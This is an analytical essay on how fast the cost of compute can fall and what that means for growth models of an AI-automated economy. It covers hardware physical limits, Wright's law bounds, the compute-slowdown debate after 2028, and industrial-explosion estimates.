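### Buildings and electrical equipment

Mechanical and electrical systems make up close to a third of a data centre's capital cost in Bernstein's breakdown. Generators and turbines account for about 6 percent, transformers for 5 percent, and backup power supplies and cooling for 4 percent each.

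No single item is large enough to change the cost of compute much. If transformers doubled in price, the whole data centre would cost 5 percent more. Doubling the prices of all four items would add 19 percent, less than half of the 49 percent by which price-performance improves each year at Epoch's latest rate.

Waiting for equipment or a grid connection can cost more than the equipment itself. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. At Epoch's $38 billion per gigawatt, such a site costs about $3.8 billion, and doubling the price of its transformers would add only about $190 million. A company facing a long delay will therefore pay much more than usual for a transformer that arrives on time, so a shortage can push prices far above manufacturing costs, as it did for memory.

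The 3 percent learning rate for everything except chips is an assumption, and the history of coal power suggests that costs can even rise. Coal plants got cheaper to build for about sixty years, then became twice as expensive in less than twenty. Data centres could also become more expensive per watt if governments tightened their rules or owners had to build their own power stations.

### How small transistors can get

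A chip's transistors are much larger than the name of its manufacturing process suggests. In a "3-nanometre" process, neighbouring transistor gates, the parts that switch the current on and off, are about 48 nanometres apart. In the industry's 2022 roadmap, this distance shrinks only to 38 nanometres by 2037. If transistors shrank equally in length and width, 1.6 times as many would fit in the same area after fifteen years, a gain that used to take less than two years under Moore's law.

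Physics would allow transistors to shrink much further. Published estimates of the smallest workable gate range from 0.5 nanometres, roughly the spacing of the silicon crystal, to 3 nanometres. A whole transistor is about five times as wide as its gate, so the minimum width is 2.5 to 15 nanometres. Today's transistors are 48 nanometres wide, which means about 10 to 370 times as many could fit in the same area. The roadmap's slow pace therefore reflects what manufacturers think they can build and sell.

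### How little energy an operation can use

Ho and colleagues estimated the limit for CMOS, the technology in almost all present chips. Their model adds the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them:

energy per operation = N · Q + N · C · L · V²

N is the number of transistors that switch during one operation, each charging one wire, and Q is the energy lost per switch. C is the wire's capacitance per unit of length, L is its length and V is the voltage.

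Q has a minimum because, by Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information always releases a certain amount of heat. Reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times that minimum. In the second term, voltage matters most, since halving it cuts the energy to a quarter. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts, and Ho and colleagues assume a lower limit between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. Wire capacitance has hardly changed since at least 2007. At the logarithmic midpoints of the ranges, wires and transistors use about the same amount of energy.

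The central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. An H100 does about 1.4 × 10^12 sixteen-bit operations per joule. To compare them, Ho and colleagues assume that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so one sixteen-bit operation uses as much energy as sixteen four-bit ones. On that assumption, efficiency can still improve about 200-fold.

This figure is very uncertain. Its standard deviation is a factor of five either way, which gives a range of roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, chips would reach the central estimate about 21 years after the H100's release, in the early 2040s, and the range corresponds to about 2037 to 2049.

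The estimate may be too optimistic for memory-heavy work because it includes the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits but not the long ones to memory. In the figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a sixteen-bit operation uses about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), while reading a single bit from external DRAM uses about 5,000. Fetching a sixteen-bit number from DRAM therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as calculating with it. Chips reuse each number many times so that they need fewer fetches per calculation, but this is harder for agents with long histories.

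### Slowing the decline and ending it

Shortages of memory and electrical equipment raise the price of compute for a few years but don't change what chips can eventually cost. New factories should reverse most of the increase, as happened after earlier memory shortages. The costs of buildings and networking slow the fall in compute prices for longer, but they can't stop it while each watt supports more computing every year.

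Only energy sets a floor on the cost of compute. The electricity to run an H100 for five years costs about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or a tenth of the chip's price. Even if chips, servers and buildings were free, compute on an H100 would be only about 11 times cheaper than it is now. The remaining 200-fold gain in efficiency would put the floor roughly 2,200 times below the present cost, assuming that electricity stays at the same price. If price-performance improves by 49 percent a year, the cost would reach that floor in about 19 years. The limit therefore matters for forecasts of AI growth to 2050, but has little effect on forecasts for the next decade.

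Other kinds of hardware might escape it. Ho and colleagues explicitly leave out several:

- Reversible or adiabatic circuits recover most of the energy stored in transistors and wires instead of turning it into heat, so Landauer's minimum need not apply.
- Optical connections carry data as light, which avoids charging long wires.
- In-memory computing does the arithmetic where the data is stored.
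- Analog circuits represent numbers as continuous quantities instead of bits.

These designs show that the 200-fold limit applies to CMOS and not to computing in general. It is much less clear whether any of them will be cheap. Reversible circuits would require a substantial redesign of the chip, and none of the four designs has had the decades of production that made CMOS cheap.

A new technology also starts a new cost curve. McNerney and colleagues note that Ford's Model T followed Wright's law closely until Ford replaced it with better cars that cost more. If optical or reversible chips replace CMOS, the first ones will probably also be expensive, and nobody can estimate their learning rate until factories have made many of them.

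## Growth models in which hardware cost sets a limit

Compute can probably keep getting cheaper for another two decades before it reaches physical limits, so for most forecasts, how fast the price falls matters more than how low it can eventually go. Growth models use the speed of that fall to calculate a growth rate for the whole economy. Hanson's model does this with equations simple enough to work through by hand.

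### Growth when computer prices fall on schedule

Output in the model depends on the general level of technology and on three inputs: labour, computers, and all other capital, such as buildings and education. Each input has a share, the percentage by which output rises when that input rises 1 percent. Hanson sets the shares at 0.25 for labour, 0.02 for computers and 0.50 for other capital. The shares add up to 0.77, so doubling all three inputs raises output by only about 70 percent.

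Investors buy computers until the last one only just pays for itself. A computer has to earn interest on its price, and it also has to make up for the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper:

earnings needed per year = price · (interest rate + rate at which prices fall)

Prices in the model halve every two years, which is a fall of 29 percent a year, or a continuous rate of about 35 percent. If the interest rate is 5 percent, a $10,000 computer must earn about $4,000 a year to cover interest and the fall in its price. Two years later an equally powerful computer costs $5,000 and needs to earn only $2,000 a year, so investors can put it to less valuable work. They keep adding machines, and the number in use grows at the rate of output growth plus the rate of price decline.

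At first, machines that could replace a worker cost more than the worker's wages, so nobody builds them. Once they are cheap enough, investors can expand the labour force by buying computers. The computer share then jumps from 0.02 to 0.27, because computers take over labour's 0.25. Growth in both periods follows one formula:

growth = (technology growth + labour share · population growth + computer share · rate of price fall) / (1 - other capital's share - computer share)

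The division accounts for reinvestment, since extra output pays for more capital, which produces more output.

| | Before machines replace workers | After |
|---|---|---|
| Technology growth | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Labour share · population growth | 0.25 · 1.5% = 0.38% | 0 |
| Computer share · rate of price fall | 0.02 · 34.7% = 0.69% | 0.27 · 34.7% = 9.36% |
| Sum | 2.07% | 10.36% |
| Divided by | 0.48 | 0.23 |
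| Output growth per year | 4.3% | 45% |

(These are continuous rates. The difference from ordinary yearly rates is negligible at 4 percent, but a continuous rate of 45 percent means that output rises 57 percent in a year.)

Cheaper computers account for about 41 of the 45 points. Their contribution is the rate of price decline multiplied by 0.27 / 0.23, or 1.17. Growth is close to the rate at which computers get cheaper because this multiplier happens to be near 1. When Hanson raised the shares by 20 percent, the multiplier rose to more than 4 and output doubled in less than six months. If people kept a fifth of labour's original share, perhaps because customers like to be served by a human, output would double every 27 months rather than every 18.

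*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the economics literature, gives a simplified version that shows the role of the shares more clearly. All capital gets more productive at a given rate, and land is the only input that can't grow. After machines replace workers, output grows at that rate multiplied by (1 - land's share) / land's share. Output therefore grows as fast as capital improves if land's share is a half, and three times as fast if it is a quarter. If no input is fixed, growth never settles at a steady rate.

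*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) ties growth more tightly to compute. It separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can do without. Growing food and producing energy are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and literature may not be. In this model, once computers can do all the bottleneck work, output grows at the same rate as the economy's stock of compute. If AI also does the scientific work, technological progress depends on the growth of compute too, and growth remains finite.

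All of these models take the rate of hardware improvement as given, so even a hundredfold increase in orders would not make computers get cheaper any faster. Hanson chose this assumption to keep the estimates conservative, but it is conservative only if higher production would speed up the price decline. If the decline depends on ever-growing sales, the assumption is optimistic, because computers in the models get 29 percent cheaper each year at no cost to the economy.

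### The long-run bound under Wright's law

Under Wright's law somebody has to pay for each fall in cost by buying more units. When X units already exist, the next one costs c0 · X^(-b). Adding up the cost of every unit so far gives all the money ever spent:

total spending = c0 · X^(1-b) / (1 - b)

Cumulative production is therefore proportional to cumulative spending raised to the power 1 / (1 - b). With b = 0.3, that power is 1.43, so doubling cumulative spending on compute multiplies cumulative production by 2.7 and cuts unit cost by 26 percent.

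Hardware cost limits growth in these models only if the Wright's law exponent, b, is below 1. At b = 1, each doubling of cumulative production would cost the same amount, so a constant budget would keep compute growing exponentially. The implied exponents for AI chips are mostly between 0.2 and 0.5.

If spending grows at a steady rate s, total spending eventually grows at the same rate, and so

growth in compute = s / (1 - b)

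fall in its cost = b · s / (1 - b)

The long-run bound is strictest when no progress comes from outside. In that case, if spending on AI hardware grows 3 percent a year, in line with the economy, and the Wright's law exponent b is 0.3, compute grows about 4.3 percent a year and its unit cost falls about 1.3 percent a year. By Epoch's latest estimate, compute has recently been getting about 33 percent cheaper a year.

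Putting the same exponent into Hanson's model shows how much of the original result came from the outside decline. The computer share in the denominator becomes computer share / (1 - b), and the separate term for falling prices disappears. Growth after machines replace workers is then

1.0% / (1 - 0.50 - 0.27 / 0.7) = 8.75%

instead of 45 percent, and computer prices fall by less than 4 percent a year. That is still three times the growth rate of the same economy before machines replace workers, which is 2.9 percent. Machine workers remain valuable in this version, but the economy can't get many more of them without paying for them.

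Hanson's own version with learning gives the opposite result, because it uses an exponent of 0.89 for computers, a learning rate of 46 percent. It also lets general technology improve with experience, with an exponent of 0.23. In this version, lowering labour's share from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time of output from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth becomes impossible. The 0.89 is the value that makes the model reproduce the usual price decline, not a measurement of learning. It comes from dividing the rate at which prices fall, 34.7 percent a year, by the rate at which the number of computers grows, 39 percent. As with milk and transistors, this calculation assumes that experience caused the whole decline, so 0.89 is better read as an upper limit.

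### How quickly the slowdown would arrive

The rate of 4.3 percent applies only after spending has grown steadily for a long time. Suppose that b is 0.3 and cumulative compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year, which requires spending to grow about 2.3-fold a year. If spending growth then suddenly drops to 3 percent a year, the 4.3 percent rate does not apply immediately.

| Year after the drop | Growth in all compute ever made | Growth in compute bought per year | Fall in cost |
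|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 230% | 230% | 30% |
| 1 | 140% | 34% | 23% |
| 2 | 74% | 22% | 15% |
| 3 | 50% | 16% | 12% |
| 5 | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| 10 | 17% | 8% | 5% |
| 20 | 10% | 6% | 3% |
| Long run | 4.3% | 4.3% | 1.3% |

At the end of such a boom, about 70 percent of all the compute ever made is less than a year old. Another year of spending at the same level raises cumulative spending by 85 percent, so experience still accumulates quickly. Each later year adds a smaller percentage.

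Chip makers would notice the slowdown at once, much earlier than AI companies. Growth in chip orders would fall from 230 to 34 percent in a single year, while AI companies' total capacity would still more than double in the first year and grow by half in the third. Growth in installed capacity would slow somewhat sooner than the table suggests as owners retired the chips they bought during the boom.

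Jovanovic and Rousseau (2002), in *Moore's Law and Learning-By-Doing*, found a similar delay when they built Wright's law into a full growth model. The higher the learning exponent, the longer the model economy takes to approach its long-run growth rate, because each fall in price makes further investment worthwhile and gives buyers a reason to wait for the next fall. In one version fitted to computers, the rescaled capital stock closes less than 1 percent of the gap to its long-run path each year, so about half of the gap would remain after almost 80 years.

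A long delay makes the bound hard to test. An economy heading for 4 percent growth in compute could spend a decade growing much faster, and its price statistics during that time would look like ordinary technological progress gradually slowing.

### When output pays for more compute

So far spending has grown at a rate fixed in advance. But compute also adds to output, and a bigger economy can buy more compute. Let a be the share that compute contributes to output, so that 1 percent more compute means a percent more output. Let r be the growth that everything else adds, and let spending on compute grow as fast as output:

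output growth = r + a · (growth in compute)

growth in compute = (output growth) / (1 - b)

Putting the second equation into the first gives

output growth = r · (1 - b) / (1 - b - a)

Suppose output rises 1 percent for some outside reason. Spending on compute also rises 1 percent, and with b = 0.3 that eventually buys 1.43 percent more compute. If a is 0.5, the extra compute raises output by another 0.71 percent, which leads to a further rise of 0.51 percent. Each round is smaller than the last, and the total rise in output is 3.5 percent. If a is 0.65, each round is 93 percent as large as the last and the total rise is 14 percent. If a is 0.7, each round is as large as the last.

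The condition for a steady growth rate is therefore a + b < 1. The table assumes r = 1.5 percent a year.

| Compute's share of output (a) | b = 0.2 | b = 0.3 | b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| 0.65 | 8.0% | 21% | No steady rate |

When compute contributes only 5 percent of output, the learning exponent has almost no effect on growth. With b = 0.3, output grows 1.6 percent a year, compute grows 2.3 percent and the cost of compute falls 0.7 percent. When the share is 65 percent, raising the exponent by 0.1 takes growth from very fast to unlimited. No available estimate of the exponent for AI chips is accurate to 0.1.

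Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* points out that growth models of this general type are notorious for their "knife edge conditions". If returns to reinvestment are slightly too low, growth eventually slows to an ordinary rate, and if they are slightly too high, output goes to infinity.

Jovanovic and Rousseau's 2002 model has the same condition. They estimated an exponent of 0.62 for American computer systems from 1960 to 1999. With a share of 0.21 for computers, their formula gives long-run growth in consumption per person of 1.6 percent a year. They also tried a share of 0.35, to reflect a broader definition of capital. This raised the sum of share and exponent from 0.83 to 0.97, close to the limit of 1, and the forecast rose to 7.6 percent even though they assumed slower growth in the workforce.

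An even broader definition of capital, in which all capital together accounts for 80 percent of output, would have violated the condition, so they used 67 percent. Because they chose that figure to meet the model's condition, it is not evidence about whether real growth is finite. The model also overpredicted American productivity growth from the mid-1970s to the end of the century, and consumption has not since sustained growth close to 7.6 percent a year.

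### The case for a slowdown after 2028

AI forecasters have made a nearer-term version of the argument, about the compute available for training leading models. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) starts from the size of the largest training systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. A site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster Blackwell chips in 2026. Nesov estimates that computing power would grow about 160-fold in those four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

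Most of that increase came from bigger budgets. A leading system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026, or about 2.35 times as much each year. If that trend continued, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the 2028 figure was borderline plausible, but the 2030 figure was out of reach unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

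If budgets stop rising, training compute can grow only as fast as hardware price-performance, which improves about 1.4-fold a year. Training compute would grow roughly 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and another increase of that size at the slower pace would take until about 2050.

Benjamin Todd's 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* also argues that neither spending on compute nor the number of AI researchers can keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds a reason unrelated to funding, which is that larger sites take longer to build. Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, needs four to five years, and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI 2030* expects exponential growth in compute and investment to continue until 2030. The disagreement is mainly about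 whether the slowdown comes a few years earlier or later.

Readers of Nesov's article disputed how sharp the slowdown would be. One argued that Nvidia would lose most of its profit margin once demand stopped growing so fast, making data centres 30 to 60 percent cheaper. Nesov replied that even a 60 percent reduction would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Another reader worked from chip production instead of budgets and expected compute to grow about 1.56-fold a year. Nesov accepted a similar figure after allowing spending to rise 10 percent a year, which moves the date from 2050 to about 2045. A few percentage points of annual growth in spending thus matter more than Nvidia's entire margin, because the growth compounds.

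### Whether less compute means slower AI

A slowdown in compute growth would matter less if AI could improve without more compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated the connection between compute and AI progress. They measured progress by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The time horizon of leading systems doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

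In the model, more compute raises the time horizon directly, by letting developers train larger models, and indirectly, by letting researchers run more of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Given that time horizon and compute had both grown at constant rates, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional. If the growth rate of research compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

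Whitfill and colleagues checked this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with training compute in a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off slightly at the top. They don't regard two families as decisive evidence.

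They then applied the relation to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50 percent success rate would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

A slowdown in compute growth would probably take time to affect AI progress. One reader of Nesov's article guessed that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to use the hardware they already have.

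### Would hardware progress slow as well?

Nesov assumes that price-performance keeps improving at its past rate after spending levels off, as do Whitfill and colleagues. Benjamin Todd questioned this in the discussion of Nesov's article. Chip companies pay for research out of sales, and keeping up the pace of improvement has required more researchers every year. If spending on chips stopped growing, research budgets would too, and Todd thought that improvements in efficiency might then drop to almost nothing. This would make the overall slowdown much worse.

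Nesov answered that price-performance has kept improving for decades, even though nobody could say in advance what would keep it going. Research also takes years to reach products, so the spending boom of the 2020s may still be lowering costs in the 2030s. Nesov presented the 1.4-fold rate as a starting point to adjust from, not a confident forecast, and agreed that the slowdown would be worse if that rate did not hold.

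The two positions correspond to progress driven by spending and by the passage of time. The table shows how long the largest training systems would take to grow another 2,000-fold in each case and in the case halfway between them.

| Why hardware gets cheaper | Growth in spending | Growth in compute per year | Years to grow 2,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar, 1.4-fold a year | None | 40% | 23 |
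| Calendar, 1.4-fold a year | 10% | About 55% | 17 |
| Half calendar, half experience | 3% | 29% | About 30 |
| Experience only, b = 0.3 | 3% | 34% at first, falling towards 4% | Almost 150 |

Todd's conclusion that gains would fall to nearly zero is probably too strong. A research budget that stops growing still pays for as many researchers as before. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress slows over years instead of stopping. Sales of phones and other products also pay for some of the research.

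The historical evidence does not clearly favor either side. Jovanovic and Rousseau compared actual prices with the prices that cumulative production predicted, after removing the long-run trend from both. The correlation was 0.94 for cars and 0.74 for electricity, so the prices of both fell faster when production boomed. For computers it was only 0.08, and price declines tended to come before growth in output. That supports the idea that computer hardware improved independently of production, at least until 1999. The wartime records, which come closer to an experiment, suggest a roughly equal split between the effect of production and independent progress, and the halfway case is the most reasonable default. In that case, compute growth still slows severely, to about 29 percent a year.

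### Assumptions that would break the limit

The halfway case also shows how much the bound depends on excluding outside progress. Several other assumptions matter as much. The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from a = 0.5, b = 0.3 and r = 1.5 percent.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Output growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All hold | | 5.3% |
| Only experience makes hardware cheaper | Outside progress lowers the cost by a further 10% a year | 30% |
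| Spending on compute grows only as fast as output | The spending share rises 10% a year | 30% while the rise lasts |
| Software efficiency stays the same | Software does 10% more with the same hardware each year | 23% |
| Other capital does not grow with output | Other capital, with a share of 0.2, grows as fast as output | 17.5% |
| General technology does not depend on output | It improves with experience, with Hanson's exponent of 0.23 | 27% |
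| Compute's share of output stays the same | The share rises to 0.65 | 21% |

More than one assumption can fail at once, but a single failure can be enough to prevent steady growth. If other capital has a share of 0.3 instead of 0.2, the loop has no steady growth rate even when every other assumption holds. This didn't happen in Hanson's economy, where b = 0.3, because computers took over a share of only 0.27.

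The results are sensitive because a is large. With a share of 0.05, outside progress of 10 percent a year raises growth only from 1.6 to 2.4 percent, and the same improvement in software raises it to 2.2 percent. Hardware cost reliably limits how much AI can add to growth while compute contributes little to the economy, but once compute contributes half of output, small departures from the assumptions can multiply the growth rate several times.

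Some of the assumptions are more likely to fail than others. The spending share can't keep rising forever, but if it eventually rises twentyfold, Wright's law with b = 0.3 implies about 72 times as much compute before growth falls back. Ordinary capital, such as factories and power stations, almost certainly does grow with output.

The assumption about software conflicts most with experience. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have multiplied what a given amount of training compute can achieve by about 3.5 each year. If algorithms kept improving at that rate regardless of what happened to hardware, the bound would matter little in practice.

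In their model it can't continue, because research needs experiments, which need compute. But the bound still fails when a is large. By their estimates, software has improved about as fast as compute has grown, so 1 percent more compute eventually has the effect of about 2 percent more. If that relation held across the economy, compute's share would in effect double, and with b = 0.3 steady growth would require a to be below 0.35 instead of 0.7. Tying software to hardware slows growth when compute is scarce and contributes little to output, but speeds it up when compute contributes a lot.

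AI might also improve its own software without more hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce and that workforce produces better AI systems. The paper lists training data and compute for experiments as possible limits on this loop. Whitfill and colleagues exclude the loop by assuming that only compute, not labour, limits research on algorithms. The disagreement is about whether a very large number of capable AI researchers could make up for a shortage of experiments, for example by choosing them better or running them on smaller models, and neither paper resolves it.

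The last row of the table concerns automation. Compute's share of output depends on how much work AI can do, and buyers will pay for compute roughly in proportion to what it earns. If AI takes over more kinds of work, a and the spending share both rise, so the bound loosens as demand for hardware grows. If AI did all work, a would approach 1, and the condition a + b < 1 would fail for any positive learning rate.

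## Growth models in which the same cost curve speeds growth up

An economy in which AI does all the work needs no outside income to pay for hardware, because its machines can build more machines.

### Machines that build machines

Let X be the number of machines, where a "machine" stands for a fixed bundle of robots, chips, factories and power stations. Measure the cost of a machine in machine-years, the work one machine does in a year. Under Wright's law that cost is c0 · X^(-b). If every machine works on building more machines, then

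new machines per year = X / (c0 · X^(-b)) = X^(1+b) / c0

Dividing by X gives the growth rate, X^b / c0. This rate is constant if there is no learning (b = 0), but any learning makes it rise with the number of machines, so growth is hyperbolic.

When X doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^b, so the next doubling takes only 2^(-b) times as long. That factor equals 1 - learning rate. If the first doubling takes T years, all the doublings together take

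T + T · (1 - learning rate) + T · (1 - learning rate)² + ... = T / learning rate

The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

| Learning rate | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 years | 1 year | No end |
| 5% | 8.0 years | 7.6 months | 20 years |
| 10% | 6.5 years | 4.6 months | 10 years |
| 20% | 4.5 years | 7 weeks | 5 years |
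| 30% | 3.2 years | 2 weeks | 3.3 years |

The last column shows when the formula would reach infinite output, so something outside the formula has to stop the growth before then.

Ten doublings multiply output about a thousandfold. A learning rate of 5 percent instead of 20 percent delays that increase by three and a half years, and even with no learning it happens within a decade. Under the long-run bound, a low learning rate held growth in compute to a few percent a year, but in these models it only delays acceleration and doesn't cap growth. The length of the first doubling matters at least as much as the learning rate, and it depends on how much work a machine does compared with the work needed to build it.

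World output is a historical precedent for growth that speeds up with size. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, while early doublings probably took millennia, according to David Roodman's 2020 study for Open Philanthropy, a grant maker. Roodman also concluded that any system whose growth rate rises with its size is inherently unstable, which is a reason not to trust the formula far into the future.

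The derivation also assumes that the number of machines in use equals the number ever made. That is reasonable for a new product, but people have built factories and power stations for a long time. If all the capital ever made is three times the present stock, doubling the stock raises cumulative production by only a third. At a learning rate of 20 percent, costs then fall by 9 percent during the first doubling instead of 20 percent, so acceleration starts more slowly.

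More seriously, the parts of the bundle may not all get cheaper. Suppose half the cost follows a 20 percent curve and the other half never falls. Ten doublings then take a little over seven years, and the doubling time settles at about half its original length, so growth is still extremely fast but becomes exponential again.

### How long the first doubling might take

*The industrial explosion*, a 2025 essay by Davidson and Hadshar, estimates the first doubling time in two ways. Both assume today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it.

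The first estimate compares the value factories produce with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturers added $2.6 of value in 2022 for every $5.4 of physical capital they used, so if all of that value had been new capital, the stock would have doubled in about two years. This is too optimistic because human labour makes up roughly half the cost of producing that capital, but automated factories could shorten the time by running day and night. Better management by AI might cut it by another factor of two to four.

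The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do work worth $240,000 a year, so a robot costing $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. But mass-producing robots would also require new factories, and building those in weeks would be very expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to one or two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers too. The estimate in the main text is about a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years".

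They expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. The learning rate is 50 percent if it takes one doubling and 13 percent if it takes five. If the first doubling takes one year, the formula gives an infinite number of robots after two years in the fast case and almost eight in the slow one. The range comes from other industries, because no trustworthy data exist for robots. Its middle value, three doublings, is the essay's figure for the whole economy. That figure comes from Bloom and colleagues' work on research effort, as does the essay's mistaken 0.2 for chips, so it doesn't measure learning from production.

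Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate a top speed for growth. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, which shows that complex things with brains can copy themselves that quickly. They also calculate how far robots could multiply before running out of energy. People have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. If robots were as efficient as human bodies, 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 100 trillion of them. That is a billion times as many, or 30 doublings. If the growth rate doubled with every three doublings in the number of robots, the doubling time would shrink from a year to a few hours. With the most favourable curve, it would shrink to less than a second, which shows how unsafe it is to extend any learning curve over 30 doublings.

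### Estimates from industry accounts

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses much more detailed data. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) US government input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other industry, and companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry holds. Binder uses these tables to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything. The mathematician John von Neumann first worked out how to compute this rate.

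The calculation is simple for an economy with one product. If each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials, 50 cents is left to invest. If that dollar of output requires 50 cents' worth of equipment, and a tenth of the equipment wears out each year, replacements cost 5 cents. The remaining 45 cents increase the stock of equipment by 90 percent in a year. Binder solves the same problem for 398 sectors at once.

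Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds one complication at a time. The table converts its growth rates into doubling times.

| What the estimate includes | Factories staffed around the clock | Every machine running every hour |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| The cost of robots and compute | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and fossil fuels | 12 months | 7 months |
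| Delays in construction and delivery | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some output going to consumption | 26 months | 15 months |

None of these estimates includes learning or new technology beyond automation. They are close to the essay's guess of about a year, although both rely on American data about factory output and equipment.

Robots make up only 1.4 percent of output in this economy and data centres 0.5 percent, while construction and machinery together make up more than a third. A $30,000 robot that works day and night, replacing labour at $30 an hour, pays for itself in six weeks, and a server does so in about a week. Even if robots and compute were free, the doubling time would fall only from 11 months to 10. The learning curve for AI chips therefore has almost no effect on how fast such an economy can grow, unless chips are far more expensive for the work they do than Binder assumes.

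Binder assumes that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations per second, but plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude. If robots cost ten times as much and each job needs ten times as much compute, the doubling time rises from 11 months to 18. Binder calls the effect of a tenfold cost increase insignificant, but it cuts the growth rate by about 40 percent. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder agreed that a thousandfold increase in compute costs could slow growth a lot, but expected such costs to fall fairly quickly.

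The estimates also describe an economy that already has the best mix of industries for copying itself. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine tools. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. In the short run, prices of physical goods would rise as investors competed for machinery.

### Growth without cheaper compute

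Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reached a similar conclusion from a much simpler model. They define explosive growth as world output rising by at least 30 percent a year. Their equation for output is

output = A · L^0.7 · K^0.3

L is the number of workers and K is ordinary capital. Technology, A, and hardware prices stay constant. Normally investment can increase only K, and each increase adds less output than the last because there aren't enough workers to use the extra capital. If AI systems can fill the workers' jobs, investment can increase L as well, so a shortage of workers never limits growth.

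The growth rate then depends on how much the economy saves and on what an AI worker costs. With American figures for capital and labour, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 · (savings rate)^(10/7)

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the cost at about $15,000 per worker, using 2023 hardware prices and the same estimate of brain computation as Binder. At that cost, growth becomes explosive if the economy saves at least 20 percent of its output, which is ordinary for a Western country. At $30,000 per worker, it has to save 32 percent. At $150,000, it would have to save all of its output, so explosive growth would not be feasible at 2023 prices.

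In that last case, falling hardware prices would still allow the loop to start sooner. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, the cost of an AI worker drops from $150,000 to $15,000 in about eight years. Once the loop is running, it doesn't depend on prices falling further.

The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies and assumes that an enormous increase in orders won't raise the price of compute. The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026 makes that assumption hard to believe for the first few years. Erdil and Besiroglu don't strongly endorse the exact result. They think widespread automation and explosive growth are about as likely as not to happen by the end of the century.

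### Research as part of the loop

Machines can also do research, which improves every later machine. Bloom and colleagues found that ideas get harder to find, but Erdil and Besiroglu use their estimates to show that this needn't stop acceleration. In the American economy as a whole, 1 percent more research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32 percent. Growth then accelerates if

returns to machines + 0.32 > 1

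The returns to machines are the percentage by which output rises when all the inputs that investment can increase rise by 1 percent. Growth can still accelerate when these returns are as low as 0.68, so a shortage of land or another fixed input prevents acceleration only if it is severe. The condition for acceleration has the same form as the condition for steady growth, a + b < 1, but with returns to research in place of the learning exponent. Simply adding the returns to research to the learning exponent would count some of the effects of research twice, because a measured learning curve already includes them.

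In a critique, the Foundation for American Innovation disputes the 0.32. It argues that returns to research would fall towards zero as the number of AI researchers grew, unless a major breakthrough raised returns again. It expects AI to speed up growth for a time, perhaps dramatically, before growth settles at a steady rate well below 30 percent a year. The objection is reasonable, since nobody has observed a research workforce that doubles every year, but the foundation does not estimate how quickly returns would fall.

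*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors, such as software and hardware, where progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. In the technological loop, better tools improve research directly. In the economic loop, research raises output, and the extra output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

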